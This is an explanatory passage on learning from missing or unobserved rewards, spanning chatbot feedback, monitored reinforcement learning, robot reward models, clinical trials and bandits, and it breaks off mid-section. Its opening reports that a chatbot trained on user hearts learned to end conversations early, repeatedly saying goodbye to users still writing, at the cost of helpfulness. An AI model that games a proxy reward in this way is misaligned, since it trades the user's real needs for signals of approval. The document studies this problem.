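*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the hearts that users can attach to its messages. About 0.1% of messages receive one. Meta labeled each message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and fitted a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. It then trained a language model on this prediction together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

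In a live test, a low weight on hearts increased the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a higher weight increased it by 28%. But the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the low weight and 2.8% with the higher one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing, and its average helpfulness score fell by 16%.

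The zeros accurately recorded which messages got no heart, and the reward model predicted well how many hearts a new version would receive. The mistake was treating the zeros as a measure of quality. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A useful answer in the middle of a conversation usually counted as 0, so training favored messages that end conversations. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since few people send a heart after a refusal.

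Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to separate disliked replies from those that merely drew no reaction. They use the example of copying a reply. If y is the probability that a user likes the reply and t is the probability that the user is inclined to react, a copy happens with probability y × t. The probability that the user liked a reply without copying it is then

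y(1 − t)/(1 − yt).

Suppose the probability y that a user was satisfied is 70% before we consider whether they copied the reply. If satisfied users copy factual answers at a rate t of 90%, a missing copy lowers that probability to 19%. In casual conversation, where t might be 5%, a missing copy lowers it only to 69%. This calculation applies SABL's reasoning with a separate silence rate for each kind of reply, and assumes that users never copy a bad reply.

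Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of rated replies by hiding some of the ratings. The reward model explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true ratings, up from 12%, 15% and 55% when they labeled every silent case as negative. However, their guarantee assumes correct estimates of who liked a reply and who was inclined to react, and a real log records only the product of the two, y × t, so a rarely copied reply may be bad or of a kind that people seldom copy.

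### Reading the next message

A user who gives no rating often writes again, and the next message may contain a complaint or thanks. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, trained a model on such messages from a game. A person sees ten abstract shapes and describes some of them, and the model has 20 turns to select the ones described. After each round of games, the original version of the model reads the person's follow-up to each selection and labels it positive, neutral or negative.

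The researchers tried three ways of learning from these labels, none of which learned from the neutral turns. The first, a policy gradient method, gave positive turns a reward of 1, neutral turns 0 and negative turns −0.1, so the neutral turns had no effect on the update, as with the zeros in Cursor's autocomplete model. The second discarded neutral turns, and the third imitated only the positive ones.

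The best results came from training the model to imitate positive turns, using labels that had no neutral option. The model's success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. The original model succeeded in only 33% of games at the end, so the players' growing experience doesn't explain the gain. Chen and colleagues found that the three-way labels had slightly fewer errors but put more of the positive turns into the neutral category. Losing those examples did more harm than the extra errors in the two-way labels. This may not hold in ordinary conversation, where a change of subject is harder to interpret than a player moving on to the next shape.

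In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with language models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Most of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. The researchers relabeled about 12,300 neutral cases as positive because the user had expressed approval in a nearby turn on the same subject. They excluded the remaining neutral cases and trained a reward model on 186,000 examples.

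Excluding silent users gives more influence to those who complain, and some complaints are unfair. Users often object when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels from such objections, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90% to 29%.

Feedback from follow-up messages is also missing at the end of every conversation. Chen and colleagues excluded the last selection in each game because no message followed it. About a third of the conversations in the Google logs contained only one user message. The user may have left because the answer was good or because it was useless, and there is no later message to show which.

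## Agents that assume the worst about rewards they never see

The last reply in a conversation has no follow-up message, no matter how many conversations a designer collects. Similarly, in some tasks an agent can take certain actions a million times without ever seeing a reward. For example, the sensors may cover only part of a building, or the human supervisor may never work in the evening. More experience can't correct the fill value for such an action, because the training data would look the same whatever the action was worth.

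Researchers call a task unsolvable if the agent cannot tell which policy is best because some rewards never become visible. In the extreme case, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call hopeless, every policy is best for some set of rewards that fits the observations. This happens, for example, when the agent never sees any reward. The agent still has to act, so the designer has to decide what it should assume about the rewards it never sees.

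### Why optimism fails

Exploration usually relies on optimistic starting values, which made untried moves attractive in the gridworld. The agent can correct these values only when it sees a reward, so it keeps returning to an action whose reward it never sees.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a button that makes rewards visible but carries a penalty. The agent is in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right end, and it starts one cell from the small coin.

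Suppose the corridor has ten cells, γ is 0.99 and the agent starts with an estimate of 1 for both coins. The left coin is one move away, so going there appears worth 1. The right coin is eight moves away, so going there appears worth 0.99⁷, or 0.93. Pushing the button first makes either trip look worse. The agent therefore goes left without pushing it, sees no reward, keeps both estimates at 1 and makes the same choice in every later episode. If the coins are really worth 0.1 and 1, it earns 0.1 per episode when it could have earned 0.93.

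Any agent can make the coins' values visible by pushing the button, unlike rewards that never become visible. An optimistic agent won't push it, because pushing is not the best move under any belief about the coins. Posterior sampling, a related method, fails for the same reason. It randomly picks one version of the task that fits the data and acts as well as possible in that version, but pushing the button isn't worthwhile in any version. Adding visible rewards doesn't help either. If every empty cell carried a penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin, an optimistic agent would still take the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

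Parisi and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that explores without using reward estimates. At each step t, the algorithm finds the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often, and divides log t by the number of tries. If the result is above a threshold, the agent goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated return. To guide the trips, the algorithm learns a separate set of values from an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the target. The agent can always see this reward, so it pushes the button whatever the penalty.

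Parisi and colleagues compared this method with optimism and four other exploration methods. Optimism worked well when rewards were always visible and moves had predictable results, but it settled on worse policies when even half of the nonzero rewards were hidden at random. The new method was the only one that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for all tasks and monitors, but it explores a great deal. In one run of 40,000 steps on a task with six cells, the agent tried every combination at least 374 times. With the researchers' threshold of 0.01, it would have needed about 1,060 tries of each before it stopped exploring.

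This method can't help with a reward that never becomes visible. Even after the agent tries the action hundreds of times, the reward model's estimate stays at its initial value, so that value again fills in for the missing reward. In these experiments, it was a random number between −0.1 and 0.1.

### The worst task that fits the observations

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* proposes replacing rewards the agent never sees with the lowest reward the task allows. In its introductory example, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. After enough attempts to see what is on the left, the agent assumes it is a snake and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

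The formal version starts from the set of all tasks that would give the agent the same observations. These tasks differ only in the rewards that never become visible. The task where all those rewards have the lowest possible value is the worst one for every policy, because lowering a reward can't raise any policy's return. A policy is minimax-optimal if it is the best one for this task. If every reward is visible under some circumstances, only one task fits the observations, and the minimax-optimal policy is the best policy for that task.

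A minimax-optimal agent assumes the worst only about rewards it can never see. If it has sometimes seen the reward for an action, it uses what it learned from those times. Replacing every ⊥ with the lowest reward is less selective. In the nine-cell grid, a fill value of −10 made the agent accept a penalty for monitoring at every step, even after it had seen what each cell was worth. Zero-filling the robot data likewise gave the lowest reward to every unlabeled transition.

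### Combining optimism with pessimism

In practice, the agent doesn't know which rewards will stay hidden. If it assumes the worst too early, it may never see a reward that would have appeared on the twentieth attempt. The paper's algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, has three parts that deal with this.

It first builds a model of the task from the agent's experience, consisting of the average environment rewards, the average monitor rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Before each episode, it works out a policy for this model, after adding a bonus for each kind of uncertainty:

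estimated reward = R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N.

R̄ᵉ and R̄ᵐ are the average environment and monitor rewards, and the three β are constants. Nᵉ is the number of times the agent has seen the environment reward for this action in this state, and Nᵐ is the number of times it has taken this monitor action. N is the number of times it has tried the whole combination, and the bonus based on N accounts for uncertainty about what happens next. Keeping separate counts speeds up learning. For example, once the agent knows that asking for a reward carries a penalty of 0.2 in one cell, it doesn't need to learn this again in other cells.

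A bonus shrinks as its count grows, and after 100 observations it is a tenth of its size after one. But if a reward never becomes visible, Nᵉ stays at 0 and the bonus never shrinks, so optimism fails again. The second part of the algorithm therefore replaces R̄ᵉ and its bonus with the lowest possible environment reward while Nᵉ is 0.

The third part prevents this pessimism from ending the search too early. In some episodes, called observe episodes, the agent ignores the task and looks for rewards it has never seen. If it has tried a combination n times without seeing the reward, the algorithm values another attempt at

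1 − e^(−c/n),

plus a bonus for combinations it has rarely tried. This expression is the highest probability of seeing the reward that is still plausible after n failures. With c = 3, "plausible" means that n failures in a row would have a chance of at least 5%. The value is then 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on the rewards that stay hidden.

In the remaining episodes, the agent follows the pessimistic model. The number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With the setting used in the paper's experiments, nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes would be observe episodes, but fewer than 400 of the next 8,500 would be.

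### Tests in which the worst case was true

The researchers tested Monitored MBIE-EB on a grid called Bottleneck, where a treasure chest is worth 1, gold bars are worth 0.1 and stepping on a snake earns −10. Entering some other cells also earns −10, but the agent never sees this. Elsewhere, it sees rewards only while a monitor is on, and each step with the monitor on carries a penalty of 0.2. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid the hidden penalties, switch the monitor off and walk to the treasure. Parisi and colleagues' method kept walking through the cells with hidden penalties because its random initial estimates made them look harmless.

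Monitored MBIE-EB also succeeded when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, though it took longer. It took 30% fewer steps on average when it started with information about how the monitor worked.

The algorithm needed both optimism and pessimism. A version with only the optimistic bonuses did as well as the full algorithm when every reward was observable, but when some were not, it endlessly revisited the cells whose rewards it couldn't observe. A version that assumed the worst but had no observe episodes did well when the monitor was reliable, because a single visit then showed whether a reward was observable. It failed when the monitor worked 5% of the time, because it gave up on rewards it would eventually have seen.

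These results don't show how much pessimism can hurt performance, because the hidden cells in Bottleneck had the lowest possible reward. If they had been harmless shortcuts, the agent would still have avoided them and taken a longer route. Parisi and colleagues' method should also avoid the cells eventually if its initial estimate is set to −10, though in tests with this setting it performed worse than Monitored MBIE-EB when the monitor was complicated.

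The paper's largest comparison covers 48 combinations of tasks and monitors. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than the earlier method in 43 of them and about as well in the other five. Every reward in these combinations was observable under some circumstances, so the comparison mainly tests how efficiently the algorithm explores.

The paper also proves a limit on how long learning takes. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal return on all but about

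|S| × |A| × H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is 10 billion, so the formula is more useful for comparing tasks than for predicting training times. Reducing ρ from 100% to 5% makes the bound 20 times as large. The researchers prove for a simpler, one-state problem that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ρ.

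Rewards that never become visible don't affect ρ or add to the bound, because the guarantee then covers only the agent's performance in the worst case. A reward that appears once in a million attempts, however, makes the bound enormous.

### The price of assuming the worst

Suppose an agent can choose between an action known to earn −0.1 and one whose reward is between −1 and 1 but is never observed. The agent chooses the second action if the designer fills in 0 for the missing reward, but the first if the designer assumes the worst and fills in −1.

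Under a third rule, minimax regret, the agent chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is what the best action would have earned minus what the chosen action earns. The known action's regret is largest if the unobservable action is worth 1, when it is 1 − (−0.1) = 1.1. The unobservable action's regret is largest if it is worth −1, when it is −0.1 − (−1) = 0.9. The agent therefore chooses the unobservable action.

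| Rule | Known action | Unobservable action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with zero | −0.1 | 0 | unobservable |
| Assume the worst | −0.1 | −1 | known |
| Minimize the largest regret | regret up to 1.1 | regret up to 0.9 | unobservable |

With one known and one unobservable action, minimax regret always chooses the same action as filling in the midpoint of the possible range, which here is 0. With more actions, the two methods can differ. Suppose the agent gets a second unobservable action with the same range. Either unobservable action could now earn −1 while the other would have earned 1, a regret of 2. The largest regret of the known action is still 1.1, so the agent switches to it. Adding an action that the agent doesn't take has therefore changed its choice. If it filled in 0 instead, it would still choose an unobservable action.

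The agent can reduce its largest expected regret further by choosing at random. If it takes the unobservable action 55% of the time, its expected regret is 0.495 whether that action is worth 1 (0.45 × 1.1) or −1 (0.55 × 0.9). Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, similarly found that a decision maker choosing between two treatments with some outcomes missing minimizes the largest regret by randomizing. Randomizing may be acceptable for a robot choosing a route but not for a government choosing a policy.

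The worst-case rule ignores how good an unobservable action might be. If the action could be worth anything between −0.11 and 100, an agent following the rule would still choose the known action, giving up a possible 100 to avoid possibly doing 0.01 worse. The rule can also lead an agent to ignore evidence. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policy maker deciding whether to adopt a new policy using data, such as results from other countries, that can't fully establish whether it is better. They prove that in a broad class of such problems, a policy maker who follows the worst-case rule keeps the existing policy whatever the data show.

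Montiel Olea and colleagues don't recommend one rule over the others, and each rule violates some principle that seems reasonable. Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones, as in the example with three actions. Under the worst-case rule, a preference between two gambles can change when both are mixed with the same third gamble.

No observation will show which rule was right about the unobservable action, so the choice of rule depends on what the designer values. Assuming the worst makes sense for a robot that could injure someone in a room without cameras, but less so if the worst outcome is a small waste of time and the best is a large benefit. The designer also has to specify the lowest possible reward, and the decision can depend entirely on that number. If the unobservable action in the example could earn no less than −0.05, the worst-case rule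 would choose it too.

### Learning from similar situations

The worst-case algorithm treats every reward separately, so it can't use a reward it has seen in one place to infer the reward in a similar situation elsewhere. A neural reward model does use such similarities. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested whether such a model lets their plant-watering robot act well where it never sees a reward.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested a plant-watering robot that sees its rewards in the left half of a room but never in the right half. Each half has four plants. A robot that assumed the worst would count every action on the right as −1, so it would stay on the left and let the other plants dry out. The researchers instead trained a network on the rewards from the left half and used its predictions everywhere. The robot then watered the plants about equally well on both sides.

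The simpler rules did worse. A robot trained with zeros in place of the missing rewards watered only the plants on the left and often spilled water on the floor. One trained only on the scored samples watered some of the plants on the right but avoided those near the walls.

The researchers measured how well the reward model generalized by dividing its average squared error on unmonitored situations by its error on monitored ones. In the half-room test, the ratio was 1.004, so the predictions were about as accurate in both halves. But this success depended on the assumption that watering a plant on the right was worth the same as watering one on the left, which the robot couldn't check.

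In the next test, the researchers violated this assumption by adding four cacti to the right half, where watering a cactus earned −1. The robot never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although its input represented them differently. A robot trained with zeros left the cacti alone, but it didn't water the plants on that side either.

The error ratio in this test was about 2 billion, but it is a poor measure of the size of the mistake because it also grows when the model gets better at predicting the rewards it can see. The error on monitored plants was close to zero, so any lasting error on the cacti would have produced a huge ratio.

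### Caution where the models disagree

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the monitored data, each from a different random starting point. The models' predictions tend to be similar for situations like those in the data and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The training algorithm repeatedly draws ten of the models, takes either their lowest prediction or the average of their lowest five, and searches for a policy that does well by these estimates. The estimates are therefore close to the ordinary prediction for a familiar plant and further below it for a strange one. The worst-case assumption gives both plants the same value if the robot has never seen their rewards.

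The test room had ordinary plants and cacti on both sides, and four plants of new kinds on the unmonitored side. The robot's input described each plant with three numbers, such as 1, 1, 0 for an ordinary plant and 0, 1, 1 for a cactus. The table shows how often the robot watered each kind per episode, averaged over 30 runs.

| Plant | One reward model | Average of ten | Lowest five of ten | Lowest of ten |
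|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New: 1, 0, 0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New: 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With a single reward model, the robot watered one of the new kinds of plant about as often as ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this plant looked especially rewarding because its code (1, 0, 0) is the opposite of a cactus's. The figure of 4.01 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

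Much of the improvement seems to come from using several models, even without pessimism. Averaging ten predictions reduced the watering of this plant from 4.01 to 1.23, and taking only the lowest reduced it to 0.75. Compared with the plain average, using the lowest prediction reduced the watering of the new plant by 39% and of ordinary plants by about 12%. The second reduction is a drawback of caution, since ordinary plants need water. The experiment measured how often the robot watered the new plants but not whether watering harmed them, so it can't show whether avoiding them was worth watering ordinary plants less.

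It also doesn't show whether caution would have saved the cacti in the earlier test, because this time the robot could see, in the monitored half, the penalty for watering a cactus. The method works only if the models disagree. If all 500 had learned from ordinary plants alone that watering anything dry earns 1, even the lowest prediction for a cactus would have been close to 1.

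## Clinical trials that count missing patients as failures

In trials of treatments for quitting smoking, researchers contact participants months after they tried to stop, and some never answer. Most trials count these people as smokers. If quitting is a reward of 1 and smoking a reward of 0, these trials fill in every missing reward with 0, the value for failure.

### The rule and its use

The Russell Standard is a set of six criteria from 2005 for smoking cessation trials with a target quit date and face-to-face contact. It counts participants whose final smoking status is unknown as smokers, unless they died or moved to an untraceable address, in which case the analysis leaves them out. The standard requires 6 or 12 months of follow-up, allows up to five cigarettes during that time, and requires a biochemical test to confirm that a participant has stopped smoking.

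*A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* (Jackson, White and colleagues, 2014) estimates from an informal review that about 80% of reports on smoking-cessation trials count missing participants as smokers. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Development of Medicinal Products for the Treatment of Smoking* (2008), in effect since July 2009, also treats everyone lost after randomization as a non-responder. 2023 guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, generally defines success as no smoking throughout the assessment period, with biological tests every week or two, so a participant who stops attending can't supply the required proof.

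Newer trials often still count missing patients as failures, but also check how much this affects the results. *Smoking, nicotine and pregnancy 3 (SNAP3) trial*, the protocol for a trial of extra support during pregnancy, counts missing participants as smokers in its main analysis. It also specifies sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation under other assumptions.

Researchers may also use different rules for different missing values in the same dataset. *Cost–utility analysis of provision of e‐cigarette starter kits for smoking cessation* counts missing smoking outcomes as failures, replaces missing baseline measurements with the average, and fills in other missing follow-up data with several random draws from a statistical model. *Cessation of Smoking Trial in the Emergency Department* counts people who didn't respond as smokers, but in one long-term analysis it carries forward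 the six-month results of people who hadn't agreed to further contact.

### Are the missing participants smoking?

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways to justify the rule. A trial can define failure as "smoking or missing", which requires no assumption about the missing participants. But this outcome has little medical interest, because quitting improves a person's health whether or not they report it. A trial can instead claim that the missing participants are smoking.

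The evidence for that claim is thin. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, a paper about an internet-based trial, cites Hajek and West's argument that people who quit smoking are keen to tell the researchers, while those who fail are embarrassed. It also cites a hospital study in which Foulds and colleagues telephoned participants who had missed appointments and found that all of them had resumed smoking. But that study covered only fifty missing participants, and people who stop answering emails from a website may differ from people who avoid a nurse they know.

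Counting missing participants as smokers also has a practical advantage, because losing a participant can then never raise the quit rate. If researchers dropped missing participants instead, a clinic could raise its quit rate by making less effort to reach people who had relapsed.

But the quit rate then depends heavily on how many people the researchers reach. *Interpreting the Outcomes of Automated Internet-Based Randomized Trials* gives the example of a treatment with a true quit rate of 20%. If missing participants quit as often as the others, the recorded rate is 20% with complete follow-up, 14% when researchers reach 70% of participants and 8% when they reach 40%. The same treatment could therefore look as effective as a nicotine patch or no more effective than a placebo patch, for which the article gives expected quit rates of 14% to 22% and 4% to 8%, respectively.

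Jackson and colleagues use data from iQuit, an internet trial of personalized self-help materials. Of the 877 people in the treatment group, 526 did not report whether they were smoking at the end. If they quit as often as people who did report and had started with the same smoking status, the quit rate for the whole group was about 22%. If they all smoked, it was 9%. Under an intermediate assumption, that the odds of smoking were about 2.7 times as high among the missing, it was 15%.

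### A low value can favor the treatment

Counting missing patients as smokers can make a useless treatment appear to help. Suppose 20% of people quit in both groups, and researchers reach 80% of the treatment group and 60% of the control group. If quitters and smokers in each group are equally likely to respond, the recorded quit rates are 16% and 12%. Researchers often call the rule conservative because it can't overstate a group's quit rate, but it can overstate the treatment's benefit by lowering the control group's rate more.

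Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas (2007), in *Analysis of binary outcomes with missing data*, examined a trial of whether adding group meetings to a television program and self-help materials helped 489 smokers quit. Counting missing participants as smokers suggested that the meetings helped. Hedeker and colleagues then dropped the assumption that every missing participant smoked. Instead, they assumed a ratio between the odds of smoking among missing participants and the odds among the rest. The meetings still appeared to help only when this odds ratio was 5, which the researchers considered extreme. If half of the observed participants smoked, a ratio of 5 would mean that 83% of the missing ones did.

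Jackson and colleagues reanalyzed the data and let the assumption about missing participants differ between groups. Smoking status was missing for 28% of the control group and 18% of the treatment group. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 favors the meetings. "Similar" means assuming that missing participants smoked as often as observed participants in the same group with the same earlier smoking status.

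| Missing in the treatment group | Missing in the control group | Odds ratio for smoking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | 0.72 | 0.44 to 1.18 |
| All smoking | All smoking | 0.62 | 0.38 to 1.01 |
| Similar | All smoking | 0.48 | 0.29 to 0.78 |
| All smoking | Similar | 0.93 | 0.57 to 1.52 |

Counting missing participants in both groups as failures made the meetings look better than assuming they were similar to observed participants, because it added more failures to the control group. The last two rows show that the trial can find a clear benefit or almost none, depending on the assumption. Jackson and colleagues regard the assumptions in those rows as quite extreme. When they gave missing participants between half and twice the observed participants' odds of smoking, the result stayed between 0.59 and 0.79, and they concluded that the findings were not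 very sensitive to the assumption. The comparison is only an illustration, since the control group included people who had been offered meetings but never came.

Counting missing participants as smokers can also make a result look more certain than it is, because the analysis treats each assumed smoker as a real observation. *Effectiveness of the QuitSure Smartphone App for Smoking Cessation* gives this as one reason for analyzing only the people who responded, though it also reports the results with missing participants counted as smokers. But leaving out people who didn't respond makes the app seem more effective than it is if quitters are more willing than smokers to answer the survey.

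### Two treatments that every rule ranks wrongly

In some trials, the usual rules for handling missing patients all favor the worse treatment. Suppose 100 patients receive treatment A and 100 receive treatment B. A helps 60 and B helps 70, so B is better. With A, 90% of the patients who improve report back, but only 30% of the others do. With B, 70% report back whether or not they improve.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
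|---|---|---|
| Improved and reported | 54 | 49 |
| Not improved and reported | 12 | 21 |
| Missing | 34 | 30 |
| Estimate with missing as failure | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Estimate with missing as one half | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Estimate with missing dropped | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A scores higher than B under every rule. No other fill value between 0 and 1 would help, because filling in c gives A a score of 0.54 + 0.34c and B a score of 0.49 + 0.30c, which is always lower. A single number can't represent both groups of missing patients, because only 6 of the 34 missing from A improved, compared with 21 of the 30 missing from B.

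To avoid assumptions about missing patients, an analyst can calculate worst-case bounds by counting them all as failures, then all as successes. A's success rate must lie between 0.54 and 0.88, and B's between 0.49 and 0.79. The width of each range is the share of that treatment's patients who are missing. The ranges overlap, so the data alone can't show which treatment is better. B could be as much as 0.39 worse than A or 0.25 better. More patients would reduce random error but wouldn't narrow these ranges unless a larger share reported back.

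A sensitivity analysis can narrow the question. If the missing patients on B resemble those who reported, B's rate is 0.70. A's rate is then lower than B's if the odds of failure are more than about five times as high among A's missing patients as among its observed ones. In the example they are 21 times as high. A doctor who knows why patients stopped coming may be able to judge whether such a difference is plausible, so Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for missing data. The analysis must allow the odds ratio to differ between the two treatments, because A's rate is always higher than B's when the ratio is the same for both.

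### Trials that assign patients as they learn

Researchers can reanalyze an ordinary trial later with another assumption. In a response-adaptive trial, earlier results affect which treatment later patients receive, so a bad fill value can harm patients before anyone checks it. If such a trial compared A with B using any of the rules in the table, it would tend to assign new patients to A, and about a hundred fewer patients would improve for every thousand who received A instead of B.

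Some of these trials assign treatments, called arms, using bandit algorithms, which have to balance trying each arm with using the one that looks better. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, simulated such trials with two treatments and between 82 and 526 patients. Up to half of the responses from either or both arms were missing. The chance of a missing response depended only on the treatment, so responses were missing at random, which is the easier case for methods that drop them.

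Chen and colleagues first had the algorithms ignore missing responses. Three of the nine algorithms illustrate the range of results:

- Current Belief always chooses the arm with the higher estimated success rate.
- Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each estimate that shrinks as the arm produces more observed responses.
- Thompson sampling chooses an arm at random, with a higher probability for the arm that is more likely to be the better one.

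In one test, both treatments worked 90% of the time, and half of the responses to one treatment were missing. Current Belief gave about 63% of patients the treatment with complete data, while UCB gave it to about 34%. A version of Thompson sampling split patients almost evenly. One sentence in the paper attributes the 63% and 34% to the other treatment, but that contradicts the paper's explanation and its other results.

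The estimates in Current Belief start at 50%, as if each arm had already had one success and one failure. Ignoring missing responses gives this starting value more influence, as it does in Q-learning. When a treatment usually works, most observed responses raise its estimate, so the estimate rises more slowly if some responses are missing. The algorithm may then settle on the other arm and never return. When both treatments usually fail, missing responses have the opposite effect, because the arm's estimate falls more slowly.

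UCB has the opposite bias because a missing response doesn't shrink the bonus. When two arms are equally good, the algorithm roughly equalizes the number of observed responses. An arm with half its responses missing needs two patients for each observed response, so it should receive about two thirds of the patients. The other arm should receive about one third, close to the 34% in the simulation.

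These biases also affected trials in which one treatment was better. UCB normally gave the better treatment to 70% to 80% of patients. That share fell to about half when the success rates were 10% and 20% and half of the worse treatment's responses were missing. When the success rates were 80% and 90% and many of the better treatment's responses were missing, Current Belief gave that treatment to fewer than half of patients.

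### What a fill value does to the assignments

Counting the missing responses as failures would cause a different problem: it can make the better arm appear worse if that arm has more missing data. If the true success rates are 80% and 90% and the worse arm has complete data, the better arm appears worse once more than 11% of its responses are missing. With rates of 10% and 20%, this takes more than 50%. The risk is therefore greatest when both treatments usually work and their success rates are close. Counting missing responses as failures also shrinks UCB's exploration bonus, because the algorithm treats each assumed failure as an observation, which makes it less likely to choose the arm again.

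The same error can affect how researchers judge the algorithms. Chen and colleagues report the number of observed successes as one measure of performance, because nobody can count the unobserved ones in a real trial. But this measure leaves out patients who improved and didn't report it. If the treatments have success rates of 80% and 90%, and half of the better one's responses are missing, a patient on the better treatment adds 0.45 observed successes on average, while a patient on the worse one adds 0.8. An algorithm can therefore score higher by giving more people the worse treatment. In some simulations with this much missing data, algorithms that explored a lot had fewer observed successes than a trial that split patients evenly.

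Chen and colleagues also tried replacing each missing response with a random success or failure. They set the chance of success to the arm's estimated success rate, or to 50% if the arm had no observed responses yet. This greatly reduced the bias in algorithms that explore a lot, such as UCB and Thompson sampling, but didn't work well for algorithms that settle early on one arm. When the treatments had success rates of 80% and 90% and many responses were missing, an algorithm based on the Gittins index, which values both current success and future learning, gave the better treatment to about 90% of patients without the replacements but only 80% with them.

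The estimates behind the replacements are partly to blame. If an arm has an unlucky start, an algorithm that explores little stops using it, and the low estimate stays low. If it has a lucky start, the algorithm keeps using it and corrects the estimate. The estimates are therefore too low on average. The bias equals

−Cov(N, p̂)/E[N],

where N is the number of patients on the arm, p̂ is its estimated success rate and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when higher estimates attract more patients. Replacements drawn from a low estimate repeat the error, and one random failure early in the trial can be enough to make the algorithm abandon an arm.

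### Several draws in place of one

A single replacement hides the uncertainty about the missing value. Multiple imputation instead creates several complete datasets, each with its own random draws for the gaps. The analyst runs the same calculation on each one and averages the results. With K datasets, the variance of the final estimate is

W + (1 + 1/K)B,

where W is the average variance within a dataset and B is the variance between the datasets' estimates. If the draws disagree strongly, B is large and the analyst reports a wider margin of error.

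The draws still come from a model, which usually assumes that missing patients resemble observed ones with the same recorded characteristics. In the A and B example, if treatment were the only recorded characteristic, this model would give estimates near 0.82 and 0.70, the same as dropping the missing patients. Hedeker and colleagues avoided this assumption by building the assumed odds ratio into the draws, but someone still had to choose that ratio.

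*Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (Chasalow, Wu and Murphy, 2025) adapts multiple imputation for an agent that must act before all the data have been collected. The agent always sees its rewards, but parts of its state can be missing. It crosses an 8×8 grid with a pond in the middle. The reward is −1 for each ordinary step, −10 for stepping in the pond and 100 for reaching the goal. Its state consists of two coordinates and a color that warns of danger.

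The agent keeps K versions of where it might be. At each step, it:

1. fills in the missing parts of each version with a random draw, based on the moves it has seen so far;
2. finds the best action for each version and picks one of these actions at random, apart from occasional exploratory moves;
3. updates its Q-values once for each version, with 1/K of the usual learning rate.

If the versions agree, the K updates add up to roughly one normal update. If they disagree, the updates spread over several states and each has less effect.

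When parts of the state were missing completely at random, ten versions worked better than one, and better than simple rules such as reusing the last known state. With one version, the agent did very badly once each part was missing more than 40% of the time, probably because one wrong guess led to the next. Five versions gave most of the benefit of ten. These results are averages over only five runs, with the best settings chosen for each method.

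Multiple imputation lost its advantage when the gaps themselves contained information. In one test, the state was missing only in a foggy corner of the grid, so a missing state meant the agent was there. An agent that treated "missing" as a separate state could learn this, and it did as well as or better than one that used multiple imputation and learned from its own guesses. The imputing agent had rarely observed its state in the fog, so it tended to guess that it was elsewhere and then count the guess as evidence. Using only complete observations to learn how the grid works reduced this problem.

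Drawing several values would probably help less for missing rewards than for missing states. A wrong state changes which Q-value the agent updates, while a wrong reward only changes the size of the update. Q-learning adds the reward directly to its target, so ten updates with random draws from a reward model have nearly the same average effect as one update with the model's prediction. Several draws would show how uncertain the reward is, but would not correct a biased model.

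### Why a reward model inherits the selection

For treatment A, the best reward model predicts a success rate of 54/66, or 0.82, when the rate among missing patients is 6/34, or 0.18. A larger dataset or a better neural network would predict 0.82 more precisely. Wei and colleagues express the problem as

E[R | S, A, O = 1] ≠ E[R | S, A].

The left side, which the model learns, is the average reward for a given state and action among the observed cases. The right side is the average over all cases.

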